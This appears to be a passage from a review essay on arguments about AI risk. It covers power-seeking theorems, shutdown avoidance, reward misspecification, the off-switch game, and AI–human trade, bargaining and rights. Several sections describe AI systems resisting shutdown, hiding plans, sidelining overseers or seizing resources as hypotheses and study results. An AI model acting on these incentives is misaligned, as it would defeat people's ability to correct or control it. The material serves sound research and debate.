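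Carlsmith makes each of his six premises conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance should put the chance of catastrophe at about 26 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 74 percent. A reader can therefore find every premise plausible and still consistently think the conclusion unlikely. With companies now competing to sell AI agents, few people would dispute the first two premises. Most of the disagreement is about whether training will produce misaligned agents and how far such agents would go.

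### Why training might instil the wrong goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the bleakest answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, not by writing goals into it, and many different goals could lie behind the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but produced people who enjoy sugar and sex and who later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. They argue that an AI could similarly do well throughout its training and then turn out to want something else when it has new options, and that hardly any of the strange things it might want would require living humans.

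Researchers have seen small failures of this kind, and Thorstad describes several. One type is reward misspecification, in which designers reward something that differs from what they want. An agent rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys hoarded keys and ignored the chests when placed somewhere with plenty of keys.

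Thorstad doubts that such failures will grow into catastrophes, because these agents were very simple. A language model, by contrast, has learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain why hoarding keys is not the goal. He asked the language model GPT-4o about a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to quickly cure cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o said it would not do this and gave sensible moral reasons.

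The refusal is weaker evidence than Thorstad suggests. It shows that the model can recognise what people consider wrong, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about which goals a system will act on. A misaligned system that understood its situation would also refuse, and Thorstad accepts that such a system would have reason to hide its plans. His point about scale is stronger, since a bucket on the head is far less serious than the end of humanity, though tests of far more capable models have also found misconduct.

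The comparison with natural selection is imperfect because no one guided evolution or checked its results, while developers can test a system, notice that it has learned the wrong thing and retrain it. This helps only if they can recognise a bad goal.

### Counting outcomes

A different approach is to assume complete ignorance about an agent's goals and work out what it would probably do. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose later among *n* other outcomes. Suppose its value for each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties practically never happen. The agent will stay on if its favourite outcome is one of the *n*. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the probability that it stays on is *n*/(*n* + 1).

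The probability that staying on is the better choice is 2/3 when it leaves two outcomes to choose from, and 9/10 when it leaves nine. Staying on is attractive only because it leaves more to choose from, not because the calculation includes a fear of death. If staying on led to just one outcome, the probability would be 1/2.

Training changes these numbers a lot. Suppose the random values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training then adds 0.5 to the value of some outcomes. Shutdown might get this bonus if developers reward the system for stopping when asked, or every other outcome might get it if they reward the system for finishing tasks that a shutdown would interrupt.

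| Outcomes open if the agent stays on | Stays on, random goals | Stays on, bonus for shutdown | Stays on, bonus for every other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 96% |
| 9 | 90% | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 99 | 99% | 49% | over 99.9% |

With the bonus on shutdown, the chance that the agent stays on never reaches 50 percent, however many outcomes are available. Half the time, shutdown's random value is above 0.5, and the bonus raises it past 1, higher than any other outcome's value. A bonus of 1 would reduce the chance of staying on to zero in every case. So if training reliably shapes what a system values, the number of alternatives matters much less than what the training rewarded. If training rewards the wrong thing, a system can be even more likely to stay on than one with random goals.

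The result also depends on the draws being independent. If an agent regards its nine outcomes as versions of the same thing and values them equally, it effectively has one alternative to shutdown, and the probability falls from 9/10 to 1/2.

### The power-seeking theorem

The best-known mathematical result in this area doesn't need independent draws. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning a rule of action that no other rule can beat for the given rewards. They define the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

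power of *s* = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of (V\*(*s*) − R(*s*))

Here V\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent had no control over starting there. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, while an agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3.

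In the theorem, "most" goals means most of the ways to rearrange any given assignment of rewards among states. Suppose shutdown is worth 3 to an agent and two other outcomes are worth 2 and 1. There are six ways to distribute those three numbers. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on, so the proportion that favours staying on is again 2/3.

Turner and colleagues prove that this generalises. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, and the long-run possibilities down the larger one include a copy of those down the smaller, with different states playing the same roles. If a set of rewards makes the smaller branch better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger branch better. So whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many ways of rearranging them among the states favour the larger branch as favour the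 smaller. In such models an agent usually cannot leave the shutdown state, so agents that maximise their average long-run reward tend to avoid it.

They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of these schemes resemble the game's real scoring.

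Turner and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. The theorem assumes that agents act optimally and that their world is finite, and neither assumption holds for real systems. It also counts all rearrangements of rewards equally, although developers try to choose good rewards and some rearrangements are much likelier than others. People don't appear in the theorem either. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they write that they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

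Later work removed some of the restrictions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many agents that don't act optimally, provided that changing a setting can redirect them from one outcome to another. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to trained systems "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". That is a big condition, and Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable* that Turner himself has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward. Clark also describes work by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who consider only goals that fit a system's training and conclude that the system would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is closer to real AI, but it is also theoretical and assumes that training produces one of these goals.

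### When more power is hard to define

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) addresses the same question with fewer assumptions about the agent's world. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles between results. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, as money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least some small risk to get it. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains an element of truth.

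Most real choices make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals would prefer. The proof holds for three or more outcomes. Suppose there are four. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

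An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Ruling out the bad outcome guarantees it a value of 1, while boosting a good one gives it only 5/6 on average. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome at 1 and three at 0, gets an average of 1/3 from ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 from boosting the good one. The two agents choose differently, so we can't say which option is more powerful without knowing something about what the agent wants.

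The difficulty shrinks as an agent comes closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because that includes whatever outcome the agent wants. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected value, unless they already expect to do very well without it or the attempt would require them to give up a lot. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals face rivals and pursuing power is risky, convergence may predict rather little, which fits Bostrom's own caveats. The theory is strongest for a single system that could realistically take control of everything, and such a system would also do the most damage if it tried.

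One person's power, in Tarsney's sense, doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings just by speaking up. Each has complete power over the pizza. One person's power limits another's only when they want different things and won't give way.

### From useful to catastrophic

Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most people don't rob banks, even when they think they could get away with it. Thorstad uses this example to separate three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to merge. He calls them Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:

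- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many agents will in fact pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

The claim that power is useful is easy to accept. The claim that agents will pursue it needs more support, because agents usually care about several things and may not be willing to sacrifice the rest for power. The claim that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree needs still more, because an agent can want some power without wanting that much. Thorstad, for example, wants a monthly salary, which is a form of power, but does not want to rule the world.

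His best objection to using the power-seeking theorem to support the catastrophic claim concerns the shuffling of rewards. In his example, he could rob an old lady or help her across the street, and he much prefers to help. He would be a robber if the values he places on those two options were swapped, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements in which he is a criminal without making him any more dangerous. Likewise, we learn little from the number of bad goals an AI could have had unless its training might really have produced them.

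He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. The counting argument implies that most agents would go there voluntarily, which would give developers an easy way to retire them. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want.

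These objections seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because Thorstad demands that it prove more than it needs to. The catastrophic claim, as he states it, is about "a wide range of intelligent agents", but Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some misaligned systems seek power. One would be enough if it were strong enough. Thorstad's bank example also relies on human scruples, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI will have scruples of its own.

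The philosopher Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. He grants the pessimists their most favourable assumption, that a superintelligence's desires are random. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

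Gallow finds that random desires bias an agent's choices towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. This doesn't contradict the *n*/(*n* + 1) calculation, in which survival was valuable only because it kept choices open. He concludes that the biases he did find "at best weakly support" the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

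Even the claim that an agent will tend to keep its desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* asks the more basic question of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and finds that two existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the instrumental convergence thesis.

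### Human override as a cost

Clark replies to Gallow with an argument that does not rely on random goals. It applies to any particular goal that takes time to achieve, whether that is curing a disease or counting sand. If people can switch the system off or change its goal at any moment, and doing so would on average set the original goal back, then the more likely they are to intervene, the less the system can expect to achieve.

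Suppose a hypothetical system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody intervenes, and there is a 10 percent chance of an intervention that would reduce this by 60. The possibility of intervention lowers its expected total by 6 units, to 94. The system could therefore gain up to 6 units by making people less likely to intervene, so it has a reason to look for ways to do that.

The result changes if people are good at catching mistakes. Suppose each intervention still loses the system 60 units but also prevents an error that would have lost it 80. Oversight is now worth 2 units to the system, so it has reason to keep it. Clark's argument applies only to what he calls a settled agent, one that expects no useful correction from people about either its goal or its own competence. An agent that is unsure about either may prefer to defer to people. The argument also excludes goals that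 can be achieved only if the people concerned stay alive and well.

Even a system that values human welfare might gain by persuading or sidelining the few people who can override it, though it can't gain by killing everyone. Clark notes that this depends on what welfare includes. If living under unaccountable rulers is itself a harm to everyone, a system that values welfare has a reason to leave human control in place. The November 2026 quarrel over handing decisions to AI was partly about the same question.

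Clark's central claim is close to true by definition, as he more or less admits. If intervention can only hurt a goal, more intervention hurts it more. The claim avoids Gallow's objection because it doesn't assume anything about which goals are common. But it shows only that an incentive exists. Clark concedes that nobody can predict that a system will act on this incentive without knowing how large it is and the disadvantages of acting on it.

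### Necessary, likely or possible

None of this work shows that capable AI must conflict with people. Orthogonality counts against that claim, because if almost any goal can go with high intelligence, a superintelligence that cares about people is possible. Bostrom agrees, though he suspects that one whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would be easier to build. The critics Thorstad and Gallow argue only that nobody has shown catastrophe to be the likely result, so they leave open the possibility of conflict.

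The claim that capable AI will conflict with people by default holds conditionally. An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown and weaken its overseers if it has a long-term goal, doesn't value human control and gains nothing from being corrected. That reason gets stronger as the agent's chances of taking control improve, and weaker as its expected gains from trade or deference increase. Whether developers will build such agents depends mostly on how training shapes a system's goals, which the theorems don't cover.

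Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that "literally everyone on Earth will die" if someone builds a superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" (quoted by Gallow). He called this the most likely result, assuming the methods of the time. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn morality well enough to avoid the worst goals. Only evidence about real systems could settle this disagreement. People may not need very precise evidence before they act, since, as Tarsney remarks, even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

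## The theoretical case that AI and people can cooperate

Clark's argument that an AI has reason to weaken its overseers applies only to an agent that expects nothing useful from their corrections. Stuart Russell and his colleagues have studied an agent whose goal is to give people what they want and which knows it may be mistaken about what that is. Such an agent would have a reason to listen to corrections, but people have to build it that way, so the argument requires an aligned AI. Two other arguments for cooperation require only a rational AI. An AI that cares nothing for people might still trade with them if their work is useful to it, or settle with them if it would lose too much by fighting.

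### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine may have the same reason to resist as Omohundro's chess robot, because it can't achieve its goal if it is switched off. Russell gives the example of a robot asked to fetch coffee.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would not disable its off switch. Their model is a kind of assistance game, in which a person and a machine both pursue what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. Here the machine is considering a single action. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

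Suppose an AI looks after a garden and is thinking of cutting down an old tree. If the owner would welcome the extra light, felling the tree is worth +10 to her. If she would miss the tree, it is worth −20. The AI puts the chance that she would welcome the light at 60 percent. Its options are then worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- shutting down: 0
- deferring to an owner who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

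The AI does best by deferring to its owner because she stops it only when its action would have been bad. Since its goal is her benefit, it loses nothing by being stopped then. A lightning strike that cut the power, by contrast, would interrupt good actions as often as bad ones, so the AI would have a reason to guard against it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. They measure the incentive to defer as the value of deferring minus the value of acting or shutting down, whichever is higher. In the garden, that is 6 − 0 = 6. If the person always judges correctly, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even an AI that is 99 percent sure does better by deferring. The proof doesn't limit how intelligent the AI can be, so even a highly capable system could have no reason to fight its overseers.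 This refutes the claim that conflict is necessary, but it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build such a system.

### When people misjudge

Real owners make mistakes. If this one judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × *q* − 0.4 × 20 × (1 − *q*) = 14*q* − 8

This is better than shutting down only when *q* is greater than 4/7, or about 57 percent. If the judge is less reliable than that, the AI would serve the owner better by switching itself off.

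The value of deferring also depends on the kind of mistakes the owner makes. An owner who approves everything is right 60 percent of the time, but deferring to her is worth −2, the same as not asking. Deferring to an overcautious owner, who blocks every bad action but also half the good ones, is worth 3.

The result also depends on how sure the AI is that felling the tree would be good. The table varies this confidence and keeps the stakes the same.

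| Confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Accuracy above which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 57% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | none |

An AI that is certain of what people want gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and a fallible one could only stop it from doing what it thinks best. Sometimes we'd want it to reason this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. The danger is that an overconfident AI would also ignore competent adults who try to switch it off.

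They also derive a formula for an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

incentive to defer = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here μ is the AI's best estimate of the value and σ² measures its uncertainty. The term *r* is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the true value, and *c* is the chance that the person overrides the AI's best guess. The AI is more inclined to defer when it is unsure and the person is discerning, and less so when it has a strong opinion and the person is likely to overrule it.

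Designers can't solve the problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible, because a system that knows nothing about what people want can't make sensible proposals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows when the AI has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same fine balance between an AI too certain to correct and one too uncertain to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the machine estimates a person's preferences from the signals they send. When the person isn't perfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the machine to keep its off switch, but it isn't sufficient, as the table shows. An AI that is 95 percent sure is still uncertain, but it won't defer to someone who is right 80 percent of the time.

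### An AI that has finished learning

An AI's uncertainty about what a person wants tends to shrink. The garden AI could read the owner's letters or watch where she likes to sit, and as evidence accumulated it would move down the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In their game, the off switch is the AI's only source of information about what the person wants. If the AI has other sources, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

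Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute between Russell's centre at Berkeley and MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation. It describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI isn't sure which colour that is, so it has something to learn from people, but nothing it learns about colours will make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

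If an AI comes to understand correctly what people want, little is lost when it stops deferring to them, because it will do what they would have approved anyway. The harm comes when it becomes certain of something false because it never considered the truth as a possibility. Deference therefore protects people much better against an AI's ignorance than against a flaw in how its designers set up its learning, even though people would most need the off switch when there is such a flaw.

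People may also value being asked for its own sake. If acting without permission makes the outcome 1 point worse for the owner, then felling a tree she certainly wants gone without asking is worth 9 points rather than 10, and deferring to her is better as long as she judges correctly more than 90 percent of the time. The Blue Rose Research survey suggests that many people do care about being asked. But the AI would have to learn that preference correctly, along with people's other preferences. The whole argument also assumes a system whose goal is to benefit people, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think today's training can produce one.

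### Trade with a stronger partner

A machine better than people at everything could still gain by hiring them. Economists have known this since David Ricardo, in the early nineteenth century. Trade depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up less of other things to do a job.

Suppose an AI and a group of people both need computer programs and repaired machines. In a month, the AI can write 12 programs or make 6 repairs, while the people can write 2 programs or make 4 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two programs for each repair it makes, while the people give up only half a program. Suppose also that without trade, each side splits its month equally between the two jobs. With trade, the people make only repairs and trade two of them to the AI for two programs. The AI makes one repair itself and spends the rest of the month writing programs. Both sides end up with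 as many repairs as they would have had without trade, but the AI has two more programs and the people have one more.

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 programs, 3 repairs | 8 programs, 3 repairs |
| People | 1 program, 2 repairs | 2 programs, 2 repairs |

Both sides come out ahead, although nobody works harder and the AI doesn't care about the people at all.

Salib and Goldstein apply the idea to an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Even if it could maintain its own servers better than any technician, steering repair robots would use computing power it could spend on finding primes. It might do better to hire people for the job and give them, say, the formula for a vaccine in return. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for its computing power. On this view, a more capable AI can gain more from trade because the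 time it saves is worth more.

### Horses and bees

Ricardo's theorem compares trade with no trade. It leaves out a third option, in which the stronger side takes what the weaker side needs to live. In the example above, trade gives the AI two extra programs a month. If it could write five extra programs a month using the land and electricity that keep the people alive, it would gain more by taking them, unless seizing them used up too many resources.

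In a passage quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, Yudkowsky answers the trade argument by pointing out that Ricardo's law didn't guarantee that horses would escape the glue factory once cars arrived, or that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. A horse in 1930 presumably still had a comparative advantage at something, but that didn't help it if its work was worth less than its hay. A commenter on the piece suggests that the trade argument may work for narrow AI tools but not for systems that can do whole jobs far more cheaply than any person.

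Salib and Goldstein accept that trade between AI and people can break down, and they think whether it does depends on what the AI is short of. Time is unlikely to be the problem, since an AI can copy itself. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for the same supply, and its best plan may be to seize the power stations and let people "starve in the dark". If it is short of advanced chips, which people don't need to survive, hiring people frees chips for better uses. They add that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That is possible, but an AI that keeps adding chips will keep needing more electricity.

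Optimists suggest that an advanced AI might find people worth protecting, much as people find bees worth protecting. People could wipe out bees, which sometimes sting, but bees pollinate crops and would be hard to replace, so people have good reason to protect them. The bees don't need to understand this arrangement or defend themselves.

The bees and the horses fared differently mainly because people found a cheap substitute for the horses' work but not for the bees'. If an AI looks after people because they are useful, they are safe only while they supply something it can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Even then, the arrangement may be unattractive. Beekeepers put hives where it suits the beekeeper, and people kept for their usefulness could likewise be healthy and comfortable without deciding anything important.

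We also leave many species alone, such as most plankton, because they don't matter to us. Some people hope that a far more capable AI would ignore humanity in the same way. That would be fine as long as its projects didn't need our space. People have wiped out many rainforest species they had nothing against because they wanted the land.

Even a weak concern for people could change these calculations. In the example, seizure is worth three programs a month more than trade, so an AI that valued the people's survival at four programs a month would keep trading. On a larger scale, an AI collecting the Sun's light could leave Earth its share and lose less than a billionth of the total. Yudkowsky answers that an AI with no concern for people has no reason to give up even that. He is right about such an AI, but a partly aligned one might be enough for human survival, if it cared about people as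 they are and not about some distorted version of them.

### Why a costly war leaves room for a deal

Salib and Goldstein also give an argument that doesn't depend on people being useful. Suppose a war between people and AIs would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has a 50 percent chance of winning the rest. Each then expects 40 percent from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 40 percent is better for both than war, so they can bargain over the 20 percent that war would destroy.

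A deal is available even when the sides are badly matched, but the weaker side may not like it. If the AI had a 90 percent chance of winning the same war, it would expect 72 percent from fighting and people would expect 8. The AI would therefore accept a peace that left people with up to 28 percent. If it were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, it would have no reason to accept a peace that left people with any share.

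Wars still happen, partly because the sides disagree about who would win. If people and the AI each believed they had a 70 percent chance of winning, each would expect to get 56 percent of the total by fighting, and no peaceful split could give both that much. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs because secrecy would make it harder to judge an AI's strength.

Wars also happen because one side can't trust the other to keep its word later. Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of winning a war against AI today, but in ten years the odds will be reversed. After the losses from war, fighting now is worth 64 percent of what is at stake to them. In ten years the AI will be able to insist on at least 64 percent, leaving people with 36 at most. The AI could promise today not to use its future strength, but nobody could enforce that promise. People then have a reason to attack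 while they are ahead, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. Historians have explained the First World War in a similar way.

A signed peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because no court could enforce it after an AI broke it and permanently disempowered humanity, or after people broke it and destroyed the AI.

### Rights that give an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein model relations between humans and AI under today's law as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves it with nothing. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't deter it from attacking, because a system that already expects its owners to delete it has little left to lose.

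The first option is to protect AIs from deletion and from unwanted changes to their goals. The owners could still make an AI work for them nearly all the time. Suppose this leaves the owners with 3,500 and the AI with 1,500. The AI would then obey, because rebelling gets it only 1,000. But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to hand over more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they get from leaving an obedient AI alone, and an AI that people leave alone does better by attacking. The protections themselves also only make people worse off, so an AI would have good reason to expect people to withdraw them later.

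Contracts are more promising because both parties gain from them. Without a court, a sale is a small prisoner's dilemma, since the buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying. A court that enforces payment removes the temptation. Contracts would be of little use to an AI whose owner could take whatever it earned, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal combines them with property rights and the right to sue.

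In their model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack. The choice then looks like this, with the people's payoff first:

| | AI trades | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People trade | over 5,000, over 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| People attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Peace and war are now both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Salib and Goldstein suggest that passing such laws could itself build trust by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

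The result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the possibility that people and AIs may value later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would in general just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange counts for 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.0006 = 5,000. With one exchange a day, that discount is about 20 percent a year, and a yearly chance of about one in five that trading will collapse would have the same effect. Bigger or more frequent exchanges would help, but an AI that expected people to change their minds soon would still have reason to attack.

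Salib and Goldstein support the model with evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These are good reasons to take the mechanism seriously, but both cases involved only humans, who could not copy themselves or double their abilities in a year.

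The rights could also make matters worse if an AI used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to them, such as bans on investing in weapons and on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight. An AI with money and contracts can be fined, unlike one that owns nothing. They would also deny AIs a right to copy themselves freely. None of this would restrain an AI that was already overwhelmingly strong, and they write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs considered for rights are that powerful.

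### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, thinks talk of rights could turn AI systems into opponents. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that controlling something more capable than all of humanity will already be immensely hard, and that it "may well be impossible" if the system also believes it may be conscious and have rights.

Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman mainly criticises Anthropic. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) treats the possible consciousness of AI models as an open question that deserves study. The company's constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Suleyman calls this circular, because Claude learns to express this uncertainty from the document, and people may then take what it says as a sign of an inner life. He also thinks consciousness probably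 requires a living body. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures and that he would oppose them for as long as he held his position.

Suleyman is right that a model's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence when its developer has trained it on what to say about them. But a system can be dangerous without being conscious, and Salib and Goldstein designed their proposal to work either way. They share some of his scepticism, since they doubt that protecting AI welfare would by itself make people safer.

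Suleyman disagrees with Salib and Goldstein about what AI systems would be like if nobody taught them to think about their interests. Suleyman describes them as "sequence completion engines" that follow instructions and have no underlying motivations. If he is right, training a system to think it may have interests worth defending risks creating an unnecessary conflict. Salib and Goldstein expect some capable systems to develop their own goals whatever anyone teaches them, and such a system has little reason to avoid conflict with people if it has nothing to lose legally. Developers could test part of this disagreement by training two otherwise identical models, including the passages about welfare in the training data of only one, and comparing how each responds when told that a successor will replace it.

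## Controlled experiments on humans and AI deciding together

Prescott's case for calm and the hope of trading with a stronger AI both assume that people still add something to what a capable AI can do alone. Researchers have tested that assumption in hundreds of experiments on tasks such as diagnosing patients, writing and programming. In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with an AI did clearly better than people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

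### Reading the averages

The experimenters measured different things, including accuracy, speed and quality. To combine the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one into Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in units of the usual spread of scores:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / SD × (1 − 3/(4N − 9))

M₁ and M₂ are the groups' average scores, SD is the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average) and N is the number of participants. The last factor corrects for small experiments, which tend to overestimate the gap. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 is a lead of about 5 points.

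People with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But the pair did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), which would be 3.5 points on the same exam.

AI agents did nearly all of the analysis. They collected 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the titles and abstracts, and accepted 420 papers. Each paper had to be peer-reviewed, in English, and describe an original experiment in which people worked with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It also had to report scores for people alone and for the pair, but not for the AI alone, so the second comparison covers only 54 experiments. The researchers did only small checks of their own. An AI from a different model family rechecked samples of the work. It agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the final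 ones, and found no wrong numbers in 30 papers.

The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The shortfall against the better party shows no clear sign of this problem, though it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments. Picking the better party after seeing the scores also slightly overstates the shortfall when the person and the AI perform about equally well, because the higher score may be due to luck.

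A more serious limitation is that the experiments have inconsistent results. In both comparisons, over 90 percent of the variation in results comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so a hospital or a software company can't assume that the average applies to it.

Pairs in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task tended to show larger gains over people working alone. They also tended to do better relative to whichever of the two performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further study, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

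### Who is better at the task

The shortfall isn't limited to generative AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. Every experiment also tested the AI on its own. According to MIT Sloan, Malone said many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

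| Pair compared with the better party alone | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| 2024 analysis, all experiments | −0.23 |
| 2024, human better than the AI | +0.46 |
| 2024, AI better than the human | −0.54 |
| 2024, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| 2024, creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
| 2026 analysis, all experiments | −0.35 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and isn't clearly different from zero, though it is clearly better than the figure for decisions.

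Who was better at the task matters much more. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The results for the bird pictures and hotel reviews described earlier follow this pattern.

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding that the AI has misjudged one.

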